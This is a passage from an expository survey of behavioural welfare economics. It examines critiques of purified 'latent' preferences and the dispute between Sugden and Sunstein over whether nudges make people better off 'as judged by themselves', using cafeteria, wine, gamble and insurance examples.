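3. Their consistency must therefore come from some way of reasoning that is available to the person and that would, if she made no errors, give the same ranking under every frame.
4. Nobody has described such a way of reasoning or shown that people possess it.

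Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect such latent preferences to exist. Therefore, when a choice changes with the frame, an economist cannot infer that the chooser made an error.

The first premise follows from the cafeteria director's problem. The second needs more defence, because one could say that latent preferences track what is objectively good for a person. Infante and colleagues reply that purification would then be pointless, since a director who already knew that fruit was better for her customers could put it at the front without working out what they would choose under ideal conditions. They also mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child has made no mistake, since chocolate really is as pleasant as he thinks. Thaler and Sunstein want to be less overbearing than this parent, and they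 can claim to be only if the judgement they follow is the chooser's own.

Infante and colleagues concede that the second premise does not hold for household energy, where paying a higher tariff for the same product is a mistake. The ranking of cake and fruit, however, has to come from the customer.

Decision theory does not explain how she would arrive at it. The theory lists conditions that a set of preferences must meet to be consistent, but these conditions do not determine which preferences a person should have.

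### SuperReasoner

Thaler and Sunstein might answer that *Nudge* does describe error-free reasoning, because it lists what such reasoning requires. They tease conventional economists for assuming that people can think like Albert Einstein, remember as much as an IBM computer and match the willpower of Mahatma Gandhi. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a man who can do all this and who also knows everything in every publication and database. In all other respects he is an ordinary man called Joe.

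Joe takes the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra for it. According to *Nudge*, the director should work out what SuperReasoner would take and arrange the counter so that Joe takes it too. But Infante and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that SuperReasoner would make the same choice under both displays.

The first draws on the economist Michael Bacharach, who studied how people describe choices to themselves. On Monday, Joe sees "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back", and prefers the cake. On Tuesday, he sees "the fruit at the front" and "the cake at the back", and prefers the fruit. He contradicts himself only if the cake at the front counts as the same thing as the cake at the back, and likewise for the fruit. Decision theory does not specify when two things are the same, so SuperReasoner could choose exactly as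 Joe does without breaking any of the theory's rules.

This probably would not trouble the director much. She could ask Joe whether he cares where his cake stood before he picked it up, and he would presumably say no. Infante and colleagues accept that the point is weaker against Hausman, who thinks people can recognise through sound reasoning that some factors ought to be irrelevant.

So Infante and colleagues grant that the cake's position is irrelevant to its value and give a second reason. SuperReasoner knows everything that the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has the willpower to take the fruit if he concludes that it is more valuable overall. But he still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and neither behavioural economics nor the theory of rational choice gives him a formula for that. If his reasoning leaves the question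 open, he is still drawn to whatever is at the front, because he has Joe's feelings. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by going along with the feeling. If there is none, his choices may depend on the display just as Joe's do.

Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Suppose the cake and the fruit normally cost $2 each, and Joe will pay $2.10 for whichever is at the front. Paying the extra ten cents would be a mistake if SuperReasoner judged the two exactly equal, but not necessarily if he has no ranking, at least on a single day. But if Joe pays $2.10 for the cake on Monday and $2.10 for the fruit on Tuesday, he has spent $4.20 on two snacks he could have had for $4.00 by taking the one at the back each day. A perfect reasoner would notice this and stop paying extra. He could still take whatever is at the front when the prices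 are the same, so his choices would still depend on the display.

Infante and colleagues make a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an inconsistent person with what she started with but less money. A rational person can avoid money pumps without having complete preferences. Someone who never trades is safe from them, though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she happened to own at the start.

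Suppose we insist anyway that a rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner's reasons do not settle whether fruit or cake ranks higher, so he might as well toss a coin. If it lands heads, he ranks fruit above cake from then on. This does not help the director, because she cannot find out how an imaginary coin fell. And since it could just as easily have landed tails, nothing about Joe makes fruit the snack he really prefers. Infante and colleagues say that a preference constructed in this way is latent in Joe "only in the most tenuous sense".

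They do not show that the ranking is undetermined for any real customer, and for some it surely is not. If the cake contains almonds and Joe is allergic to them, SuperReasoner will take the fruit wherever it is placed. But as long as the ranking *could* be undetermined for a customer who makes no mistakes, we cannot infer error from changing choices.

### Slow thinking and attention

Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Thaler and Sunstein organise their review of the evidence around this distinction, so one could take the inner rational agent to be System 2.

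Several economists have built models along these lines. In one by Bernheim and Rangel, a drug addict has a "cold" mode, in which he can solve difficult planning problems, and a "hot" mode, in which he responds automatically to cues. Infante and colleagues accept that this may be a reasonable way to represent someone who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They are more sceptical of Fudenberg and Levine's two-system model, which is meant to explain why students in laboratories are so cautious about gambles. In that model, the typical student has limited her own access to cash to control her spending.

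The main difficulty is that slow thinking need not be consistent. A customer who reflects on whether to choose cake or fruit still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and nobody has shown that she will reach the same answer however the food is displayed. Infante and colleagues add an evolutionary argument. The automatic processes are older than the reflective ones, so they must once have produced reasonably successful behaviour unaided. The reflective processes may serve mainly to help when the automatic ones have difficulty, so we have no special reason to think they could guide a person's life by themselves. This argument is more speculative, but the main difficulty does not depend on it. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a form of purification but agrees that System 2 cannot be the inner rational agent.

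Sugden looked for the agent in models of attention instead. The hungrier the Amsterdam office workers were, the more they presumably attended to whatever made a chocolate bar better than an apple. To call this a distortion, we need to know how much attention each quality deserves. If we give every quality equal attention, the result depends on how we count the qualities, so this standard isn't neutral. Suppose the chocolate bar is better by 3 points for taste, and the apple by 2 points for its effect on the body. With equal weights, the chocolate scores higher. If we count health and slimness as separate qualities, with 2 points each, the apple scores higher, by 4 points to 3. Sugden makes this point with health and slimness, and one could do the same with taste and texture.

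He also examined the wine model of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In his version, a shopper rates a French wine 9 for quality and an Austrian wine 6. They cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and $50 and $40 in a restaurant. The French wine is one and a half times as good. It costs twice as much in the shop, so the price stands out, but only one and a quarter times as much in the restaurant, so the quality stands out. This shift in attention is enough to explain why someone might buy the Austrian wine in the shop and the French wine in the restaurant.

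The model also contains a "rational" preference, which gives price and quality equal weight, but Sugden argues that it plays no part in explaining the switch. A small calculation supports his argument. Suppose the attribute that stands out has a weight of 4/3 and the other has a weight of 2/3. Ann values each point of quality at $3, so the French wine's three extra points are worth $9 to her. Bob values each point at $4, so they are worth $12 to him. The French wine costs $10 more in both places, so Ann's "rational" preference is for the Austrian wine and Bob's is for the French.

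| | Extra quality, as Ann weighs it | Extra quality, as Bob weighs it | Extra price, as both weigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $6.00 | $8.00 | $13.33 |
| Restaurant | $12.00 | $16.00 | $6.67 |

Ann and Bob both buy the Austrian wine in the shop and the French wine in the restaurant. How much a person values quality matters in the model, since someone who valued each point of quality at only $1 would never buy the French wine. But calling the equal-weight ranking the true one explains nothing further about Ann or Bob.

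### Savage's second thoughts

Leonard Savage may seem to be the kind of person purification requires. He noticed that two of his choices among Allais's four gambles conflicted, and he corrected one of them by imagining the gambles as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
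| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so he decided to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. His two preferences were therefore inconsistent, and he had to reverse one. To decide which, he asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and it seemed to him that he had "corrected an error".

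Infante and colleagues point out that the question about the gift introduces a third choice. Savage's first two choices conflicted, and he used the third to settle the conflict because he felt surer of it. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, and Savage himself described the process as reflection rather than deduction. But someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have reasoned in the other direction and given up Gamble 1.

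Savage also had a motive that most people lack, because he had already accepted the axioms of expected utility theory and found it intolerable to hold preferences that broke them. He admitted that his original choices still attracted him. His example shows that someone committed to the theory can find preferences that satisfy it and that he is willing to live with. It does not show which of the two choices a person without that commitment would give up, or whether she would give up either. Savage's revised ranking has a good claim to be his own judgement, since he reached it by his own reasoning and stood by it, but an analyst who revises Joe's choices on his behalf cannot say that Joe did either of these things.

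### What did Joe get wrong?

An analyst who corrects Joe's Allais choices should be able to say what mistake Joe made. The method of Bleichrodt and colleagues replaces Joe's decision weights with the true probabilities, as if he had misjudged the chances. But the experimenter has just told him that the chance of winning nothing in Gamble 2 is 1 percent, and he will say so if we ask him.

Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler thinks that tails is due after three heads. If we ask him, he will probably say that tails is more likely, which is false. Joe, by contrast, has no such false belief. His choices only look *as if* he did to someone who assumes that he is calculating expected utilities. Infante and colleagues argue that he is very unlikely to be doing this, even though expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well. People tend to like larger prizes and better chances of winning them,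 and almost any way of choosing that reflects these tendencies will roughly fit the theory.

A person can make a mistake without having a false belief. Someone who knows that the spider in her bath is harmless, and still will not get in, may agree that she is overreacting. But in that case her agreement is what justifies calling it a mistake, and the analyst cannot derive Joe's agreement from an equation.

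Infante and colleagues suggest that a sensible way of building models has led many economists to think they can identify people's errors from equations. To predict behaviour better, economists add psychological variables, such as loss aversion, to a standard utility function. Setting those variables back to their standard values restores the simpler model, but it does not necessarily remove the person's mistakes, even though it seems to.

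### Regularisation

Infante and colleagues offer these economists a way to keep their equations, which they call regularisation. It means adjusting the data to fit a model without claiming that the adjusted version was there all along. For example, an economist's model of where unemployed people live might give every job seeker one home. Some real people have two addresses and others have none, so she assigns each of them a single location by a more or less arbitrary rule. She does not claim that a man with two flats has a true home that he has failed to recognise.

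A doctor could treat a patient's conflicting answers in the same way. She may use the corrected utility of 0.82 for life with chronic pain because she needs consistent numbers, but she should not say that the patient really felt that way or had made an error.

Beck objects that this gives up too much. If the planner adjusts people's preferences to suit his own model, the result is poor evidence of what is good for them. The objection has some force, because the correction nearly doubled the value of curing the pain. If the rule behind the correction is arbitrary, the hospital's decision about which treatments to fund is partly arbitrary too. Infante and colleagues describe regularisation as a significant retreat from what behavioural welfare economists have claimed. A cafeteria director who makes the same retreat may still put the fruit first, but she can no longer tell her customers that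 this makes them better off by their own judgement.

### The exchange with Hausman

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, found three criticisms in the paper and questioned all of them. The methodological criticism is that psychology provides no basis for attributing purified preferences to anyone. The epistemological criticism is that there is little evidence about what those preferences are. The normative criticism is that policies should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences.

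Hausman agreed that there are no inner rational agents, but denied that purification needs them. In Hausman's main example, as Beck describes it, someone cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for it, but occasionally goes on a sugar binge and regrets it straight afterwards. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit to a sugary cake if she were fully rational. We learn this from her concern for her health, her knowledge and her regret, which are all ordinary features of her psychology.

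Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that they doubt there is any general reason to believe that latent preferences exist. They say they were not pressing the epistemological criticism, that these preferences are hard to discover, or the normative criticism, that governments should not impose them, since both criticisms accept that the preferences exist.

They then retell the example with Joe as the eater, and leave out the word "binge". This Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about life's small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks there is room for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, when he is not hungry and can see his waistline, he deeply regrets having bought the cake. In the cafeteria, with the cake in plain view, he weighs the same considerations and chooses the cake. If he had brought too little money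 and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he would have regretted that. Anyone who treats Joe's judgment at the mirror as his true one is assuming that he weighs these considerations correctly there and incorrectly in the cafeteria.

Hausman had also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer with preference reversal, which Hausman had written about. To learn which of two options a person prefers, we can ask her to choose between them or to say how much money each is worth to her. Neither method is obviously biased. Yet for some pairs of options, people systematically choose one and put a higher price on the other.

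Infante and colleagues have shown that regret alone does not identify a true preference, because a person may regret either choice. But they have not refuted Hausman's example, because they have changed it. Hausman's eater regrets only the sugar, while their Joe would also regret missing the cake. Presumably there are people of both kinds.

In February 2015, Kahneman read a draft of the first paper and disagreed with it in emails that Sugden later published. He said that people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others, for example those they make when they are calm and have time to think, and he thought we could ask them which ones. The standard could then rest on each person's own view of which context suits her best.

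Kahneman gave two examples from informal observation. In the first, he and Tversky asked people whether they would replace a lost ticket, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing its price in cash. People who first refused to replace the ticket often changed their minds after hearing the question about cash. Those who heard the cash question first said they would buy a ticket, and did not change their answer when asked about the lost ticket. People seemed to regard one answer as more truly theirs. But in the second example, he and Tversky described the same policy first in terms of lives saved and then in terms of lives lost. People who gave conflicting answers were dumbfounded and could not say which was the real one.

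Kahneman concluded that the true self has answers to only some questions, and he did not claim that those answers are fully consistent. Sugden replied that wherever people do have a stable view of which context reveals their true self, they have a latent preference on that question, but he doubted that this happens as often as Kahneman believed. For example, Joe might say at the mirror that his true self is the one at the mirror, then disagree in the cafeteria. By the end of the exchange, both men regarded how often people have such stable views as a largely empirical question, though neither had offered systematic evidence on it.

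### Which premises survive

The first premise survives if it is limited to the choice at hand. A director arranging cake and fruit needs to know that her customers' latent ranking of the two is stable. She does not need them to have consistent preferences about everything, and Sugden told Kahneman that he was not demanding this.

The second premise applies to Thaler and Sunstein, who promised to go by people's own judgement. Hausman can resist it, but only a little. He uses preferences as evidence of well-being and can combine them with other evidence, but Infante and colleagues read him as tying a person's well-being to what matters most to her, which is again something for her to judge.

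The third premise is the doubtful one, because it can mean two things. It may mean that people must have a general faculty for ranking any options without error. Purification does not require that, since Hausman's sugar eater can have a settled view about cake without having one about everything else. Or it may mean only that she would reach the same verdict on cake and fruit in every setting in which she was thinking clearly. Purification does require this, but such consistency is not mysterious, and we could begin to test for it by asking her at the mirror, at the counter, and before and after lunch. The reply to Hausman adopts something close to this second meaning when it defines the inner rational agent as a mere capacity for judgements that do not depend on context. Such an agent may well exist for some people and some choices.

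The fourth premise was true of the work that Infante and colleagues reviewed. None of those economists described how error-free reasoning would rank a mug against money, or cake against fruit. Hausman's sugar eater suggests how to identify a latent preference in one case, but not how reasoning would produce one in general. Hausman himself later wrote, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), that the standard of purified preferences is inconsistent with the finding that people lack a stable ranking.

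Infante and colleagues have therefore shown that a choice architect cannot establish that people are making a mistake merely by observing that their choices change with the frame, though they have not shown that latent preferences never exist. She needs further evidence from the people concerned. Thaler's dinner guests gave him some when they thanked him for taking away the cashews, but a customer who simply takes whatever is at the front of the counter hasn't given the director any such evidence.

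## Sugden and Sunstein on what "as judged by themselves" means (2016–2019)

A choice architect who wants to follow people's own judgement needs evidence of it, and what counts as evidence depends on what "as judged by themselves" means in *Nudge*. Sugden argued in 2016 that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings. Sunstein replied in 2017, and Sugden answered him.

### A wide reading and a narrow one

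On the wide reading, a nudge makes a person better off by her own judgement if it leads her to what she would have chosen without error. On the narrow reading, it does so only if it leads her to do something she already endorses but is failing to do. Philosophers call this failure akrasia, which means knowingly acting against a judgement one still holds.

Thaler's dinner guests fit the narrow reading, because they seem to have wanted to stop eating the cashews even as they ate them. Tom, the dieter at the business dinner, may fit it too. Sugden can easily imagine him ordering a crème brûlée while admitting that he is acting against his better judgement.

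Sugden gives the name Bill to the man in *Nudge* who eats a high-fat diet for years before his heart attack. Bill thinks throughout that he is eating sensibly, so he is not falling short of his own judgement, and the narrow reading does not cover him. More generally, a person who is doing his best with the information and reasoning powers he has can hardly believe that he is acting against his better judgement. The narrow reading therefore leaves out most mistakes that come from ignorance or limited cognitive ability. Yet Thaler and Sunstein think people need nudges most for decisions prone to such mistakes, including rare and difficult ones, such as choosing a college, that give them little chance to learn from experience.

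The wide reading does cover Bill, but it makes the clause a much weaker protection against other people's opinions. When Thaler and Sunstein discuss obesity, they cite its links to heart disease and diabetes and say it would be "quite fantastic" to suggest that everyone is choosing the right diet. Sugden points out that they do not identify any particular error of reasoning. They start from the belief that obesity is bad for people and infer that obese people must be making errors. He calls this argument "straightforwardly paternalistic". He says its advocates should defend it openly as paternalism, but does not say that being paternalistic makes it wrong.

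Bill's case is less clear-cut than Sugden makes it. Bill presumably wants to avoid a heart attack, so he may have a false belief about how to reach his own goal. If he learns the facts and switches from butter to fish, he will probably call his old diet a mistake. But he might prefer to keep eating butter and take the risk. A warning label leaves that decision to Bill, whereas a shopkeeper who moves the butter out of sight has to guess what he would decide.

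### Jane's questionnaire

Sugden suspected that few people who ignore dietary advice see themselves the way Tom might see himself. To explain why, he imagined a questionnaire for Jane, a cafeteria customer who is in good health but seriously overweight. She knows what dieticians recommend and usually chooses the cake anyway. The questionnaire lists possible reasons and asks which best represents her own.

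| | Jane's reason | What might lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | She always resolves not to have cake, but can't resist when she sees it | Weak self-control |
| (b) | She loves sweet and fatty food, and living to a great age does not appeal to her | A taste, and perhaps a failure to imagine what old people enjoy |
| (c) | She will eat better when she is a few years older | Procrastination, or a mistaken idea of what her older self will be like |
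| (d) | Most people she knows eat as much sugar and fat as she does | Copying other people |
| (e) | Her grandparents were thin and died young, so she may too | Trusting personal experience over statistics |
| (f) | Her grandparents were fat and lived long, so she may too | Trusting personal experience over statistics |
| (g) | Experts keep changing their advice | Adjusting her beliefs to suit her tastes |
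| (h) | She puts on weight whatever she eats | Self-deception about how much she eats |

Jane admits to a failure only in (a). In the other answers she says that she is doing what is best for her and that the advice does not suit her case. Sugden guesses that most people would prefer one of these other answers, because they do not like to explain their own behaviour as error.

He saw that this test might look rigged, since only (a) requires a confession, so he rewrote it. In the new version, Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often, but she has it when she is in the mood, because she doesn't believe in being "obsessive about my resolutions". This answer is hard to reconcile with the planner-doer model, in which the planner represents a person's real interests, because Jane approves of her lapses while she is calm and has no cake in front of her. An observer might think she is making excuses.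 Sugden replies that Jane's judgement matters here rather than the observer's, and that a person can coherently value spontaneity.

The questionnaire is a thought experiment, so we cannot learn from it how many people would give each answer. It also groups quite different answers together. In (b) and the rewritten (a), Jane describes what she values, and nobody can correct her by citing a fact. In (e) to (h), she makes claims about the world that may be false. If she says she puts on weight whatever she eats, she may well want to be thinner, and accurate information about calories could help her towards that goal. The narrow reading excludes her because she does not think she is making an error, but it seems too strict to say that such information would go against her own judgement.

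### Sunstein's three categories

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) allows for people like this. He sorts cases by what the person wanted before the nudge.

Some people have a clear preference before they are nudged. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines, but sometimes forgets. When his doctor texts him reminders, he takes them and is very glad to have been reminded. Meredith wants to lose weight and does so once restaurants print calorie counts on their menus. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it, and she is pleased when the university makes enrolment automatic.

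Others have a self-control problem and know it. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started and has not been able to quit. The government then requires graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. He cannot bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad he did.

The remaining people have no settled preference, or have one that the nudge itself produces. For example, Mary would prefer whichever health insurance plan was her default, whether a cheap "Bronze" plan with limited cover or an expensive "Gold" plan with generous cover, and would have no interest in switching.

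Sugden accepted that the standard works for Luke and Meredith as well as for Ted. His narrow reading had left out cases like Meredith's, where the difficulty was a lack of information. He and Sunstein therefore agree that a nudge can serve a person's own judgement by helping her towards a goal she already has, even if she didn't know she was falling short of it.

But Sunstein stipulates that the people in his stories are glad. His categories also sort people, whereas a choice architect usually has to apply one nudge to everybody. The pension default that suits Edna also enrols a colleague who would rather pay off her debts first, and another who, like Mary, will be content with whatever she gets. Smokers who have no wish to quit see the same pictures on their cigarette packets as Ted does. Sunstein says it is self-evident that many people have clear prior preferences, and he is probably right,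 but to tell whether a particular default makes people better off by their own judgement, one also needs to know how many of the people it affects are like Edna and how many are not.

### How many people admit to a self-control problem?

Sunstein tested Sugden's guess about self-control by surveying about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He told them that many people believe they have an issue of self-control, "whether large or small", such as with eating, smoking, drinking or saving. He then asked whether they believed they had one themselves. Of those who answered, 55 percent somewhat agreed, 15 percent strongly agreed, 22 percent disagreed and 8 percent were neutral.

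Sunstein calls this a preliminary test. With 200 respondents, the 70 percent agreement rate has a margin of error of about six points, but the wording is a bigger problem. Sugden (2017) objects in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* that a person could agree because of any weakness, however small, in any part of her life. He adds that the opening words about what many people believe are "a classic nudge". In Sunstein's own example of a successful nudge, a student cuts down on alcohol after her university tells her how little most students drink.

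The answers also don't show what help people would welcome. For example, someone who agrees because she spends too much on clothes has not asked anyone to move the cake.

Sugden would rather look at how many people use devices that openly restrict their own future choices. He cites a news report about a British betting firm whose online customers could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. The firm had 2.7 million online users, who locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. If every lock-out came from a different customer, just under 6 percent of users would lock their accounts in a year.

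These figures are better evidence than survey answers in one respect, because the customers gave something up. But they probably understate the problem. A gambler may know that he has lost control and still not press the button, perhaps for the same reason that he keeps betting. Some of the 2.7 million may hardly ever bet, and so have nothing to restrain. According to the news report, the firm complained that the button was hurting its profits, which suggests that the people who used it had bet more than most. Gambling may also be a poor guide to eating, because people can't lock themselves out of eating altogether.

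Sunstein's question counts almost any weakness, and Sugden's figures count only people who took a drastic step. The true share of people who would acknowledge a self-control problem about, say, their diet could lie almost anywhere in between. (Economists have studied the take-up of such commitments in other settings, with more careful designs.)

### Do people want nudges for themselves?

In the title of his 2016 paper, Sugden asks whether people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles. Sunstein took this as an empirical question and answered yes. He cited surveys in which strong majorities endorsed such nudges in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia.

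Sugden replied that approving of a policy is different from wanting it for oneself. A voter may think that other people need a push towards the salad, and accept the same push as a minor inconvenience in order to help them. Sunstein had anticipated this objection and cited an experiment that seemed to answer it.

In that experiment, reported in *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) asked 800 Americans about ten nudges. Some respondents read what each nudge would do for "you", and others read what it would do for "people" and for all members of society. Both groups rated their support from −3 to 3. With either wording, average support was about 0.2 for defaults and about 1.7 for nudges that gave information.

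Sugden also cited a 2014 study by Cornwell and Krantz that points the other way. They varied the wording similarly and found more support for policies when the rationale referred to how "people" behave rather than how "you" behave. Their respondents also thought the policies less likely to work when the wording used "you", which seemed to account for the difference in support. People may believe that others are easier to influence than they are themselves.

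It is hard to answer Sugden's question from either study. Only three of the sixteen policies that Cornwell and Krantz used were nudges, and most of the rest were taxes, penalties or subsidies. In Jung and Mellers's experiment, as Sugden notes, the nudges would affect everyone whichever wording people read, so a respondent who supported a nudge for "you" might still have had her neighbours in mind. None of their ten nudges concerned food, drink or tobacco. In an earlier survey of 250 people by Jung and Mellers, 58 percent supported putting salads and other low-calorie food first in school cafeterias, but few of the adults answering would have been eating there.

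Their results do show that people distinguish sharply between kinds of nudge. In the larger study, 82 to 88 percent of respondents supported each nudge that gave information, while 39 to 61 percent supported each default. Respondents also saw the defaults as a greater threat to their autonomy. People seem more willing to accept help with a decision than to have somebody arrange the outcome for them, and the cafeteria director who moves the fruit is closer to arranging the outcome.

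### The GPS and its destination

Sunstein rejected Sugden's claim that the clause was there to fend off the charge of paternalism. He and Thaler embrace a mild form of paternalism, he wrote, and the purpose of the clause is to "discipline" it, by which he means limiting what paternalists may do. He compared a good nudge to a GPS device. The driver chooses where to go, and the device identifies the best route. It is paternalistic in the sense that it is supposed to know better than she does how to get there, but it leaves the destination to her. Sunstein calls this a paternalism of means, as opposed to ends, though he allows that the two are not always easy to separate. (Elsewhere, Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, gives a similar reason for calling nudges paternalistic: they may make up for missing information or a bias.)

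Sugden answers that if a GPS device is paternalistic, then so are a road atlas, a car mechanic and a chef, and the word "paternalistic" no longer means anything useful. He accepts that Thaler and Sunstein are open about their paternalism, but he still thinks they use the "as judged by themselves" clause to reassure people who dislike paternalism, as in their remark about "some bureaucrat".

Sugden and Sunstein could both be right on this point. A rule meant to limit what paternalists may do will reassure people who fear them, as long as it actually limits them.

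The GPS comparison works well for Luke, who has told his doctor his goal, but a cafeteria customer has not stated one. If Jane would give answer (b), she already knows how she could live longer and does not want to do it, so a director who puts the cake at the back is steering her towards somebody else's goal.

Scoccia (2018), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, raises this objection to nudges against smoking and overeating. Libertarian critics had argued that both are often perfectly rational. Scoccia thinks it is hard to say whether they are, but he agrees with the critics that Thaler and Sunstein do not take the true preferences of smokers and overeaters seriously. He concludes that one cannot defend these nudges as a paternalism of means that defers to people's own ends. The only defence left is what he calls "prudential" paternalism, which appeals to people's own good. Given what many smokers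 and overeaters actually want, this will often amount to a paternalism of ends.

Sunstein could reply that a nudge that goes against Jane's wishes fails the standard, so the standard is working as it should. He says himself that it would be easy to invent cases in which a nudge leaves people worse off by their own judgment. But this reply commits him to opposing a nudge, or at least counting its drawbacks, wherever many people are like Jane. Showing that the nudge makes people healthier would not be enough. Thaler and Sunstein based their argument about obesity on health risks and did not ask how many overweight people would give answer (b).

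### Before or after the nudge

Whether a nudge makes someone better off by her own judgement may depend on when we ask her. Jonathan, another of Sunstein's characters, likes talking on his phone while he drives. After seeing some vivid warnings he stops, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. His earlier judgement was against the nudge and his later one is in favour. (Drivers on the phone also endanger other people, so there is a case for the warnings whatever Jonathan thinks.)

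Mary had no earlier judgement to consult, and afterwards she favours whichever plan she has. Sunstein accepts that the standard therefore can't determine whether Bronze or Gold is better for her. He sees "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", by which he means asking directly which plan would make her life go better. He also mentions the possibility of finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively.

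He maintains that the standard still narrows the options. Gretchen tends to eat high-calorie meals and likes them a lot. Her employer rearranges the cafeteria so that salad and fruit are easiest to see and reach, and she now eats those and likes them a lot too. If she had disliked the salad, the new arrangement would have failed the standard. Similarly, if a fourth insurance plan covered almost nothing and Mary would resent having it, her employer could not make it the default under the standard.

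This excludes very little if people come to approve of nearly any default once they have it. The students who received coffee mugs placed a high value on them within minutes. Sunstein himself quotes the last lines of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero has come to love Big Brother, and admits that it may not be entirely comforting for a nudge to pass the test by changing what people want.

Sugden's main objection in his rejoinder is that Sunstein describes nudges as if they changed preferences permanently. In Sugden's view, a nudge changes the context of a choice, and a context-dependent preference can change back. He discusses Sunstein's case of Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if she advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having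 it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy with his decision either way. But if Thomas agrees and then, shortly before surgery, reads a medical website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused.

The doctor wants to know how to present the operation so that Thomas is better off by his own judgement. She cannot find out by asking him, because he will endorse the presentation that stressed the benefits if he is thinking about the benefits, and the one that stressed the risks if he is thinking about the risks. Sugden argues that if a person's judgement changes with the context, it cannot determine the context in which they should choose.

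This objection is weaker in Mary's case than in Thomas's, because she may go on preferring her Gold plan for years, whatever she reads about insurance. Neither writer offers evidence on whether people's approval of a default usually lasts. But even lasting approval would not help Mary's employer choose a default, because she would have preferred Bronze for just as long if she had been enrolled in that instead.

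Sugden and Sunstein therefore agree that the standard does not determine which plan to choose for Mary, but they disagree about what her employer should do next. Sugden reads *Nudge* as implying that inquiring directly into her welfare would mean reconstructing her latent preferences, which brings back the problem of the inner rational agent. Sunstein could avoid that problem by comparing her health and her bills under the two plans, but then someone other than Mary would have to decide how much each matters.

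Sunstein's statement of the standard leaves room for this. He first writes that the lodestar is people's own judgements, and then, "to be a bit more specific", that it is welfare, and that people's judgements are a good way to test for it. An architect who follows the second version may overrule Mary whenever he has a better test. Sugden suggests treating the first version as the rule choice architects must follow and the second as the reason for the rule. That would keep the promise in *Nudge*, but it would give an architect no guidance when people's judgements depend on what he does.

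### Experiences that change the judge

According to Fabian and Dold's *Agentic preferences* (2022), Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2019 paper that a nudge meets the standard as long as people assent to it afterwards. Fabian and Dold object that this would permit manipulation. Their example is a cafeteria that switches to smaller plates. Supporters say that large plates create a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and that customers are just as satisfied with small ones. But people may also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat, in which case the small plate could be introducing a bias instead of removing one. We can't tell which is happening from the customers' satisfaction.

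Paul's own work concerns more drastic changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience is transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also alters her core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example.

Paul (2014) illustrated the difficulty with a one-time chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would also be undead. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. Their approval is sincere and informed, but they are judging as vampires, and if you stayed human you might be just as glad of your choice.

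Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard is indeterminate for decisions like this, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Mary's case is similar, but better information could help her, since she can at least read the terms of both plans before she enrols. Nobody can have complete information about a transformative experience in advance, because some of it comes only from having the experience, which also changes the person's preferences. The wide reading of the clause has a problem here too, because a version of the person who knew everything relevant would already have been through the change and would no longer judge by the preferences of the person who has to decide. Paul and Sunstein think comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, though they acknowledge serious questions about whether the two lives can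 be measured on a common scale.

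## Defences and replacements of the hidden-preference standard (2016–2026)

Mary will be content with whichever health plan she gets by default, so her employer cannot use her own judgement to choose the default. Since 2016, several philosophers and economists have tried either to repair the idea of a purified preference or to give choice architects a different standard. Mary's case is a hard test for all of these proposals, and adding numbers to it makes their answers easier to compare.

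Suppose that under the Bronze plan she pays $2,000 a year plus the first $6,000 of her medical bills. Under Gold she pays $4,000 a year plus only the first $1,000. In three years out of four she has no bills, and in the fourth her bills exceed $6,000.

| | Cost in a good year | Cost in a bad year | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | $2,000 | $8,000 | $3,500 |
| Gold | $4,000 | $5,000 | $4,250 |

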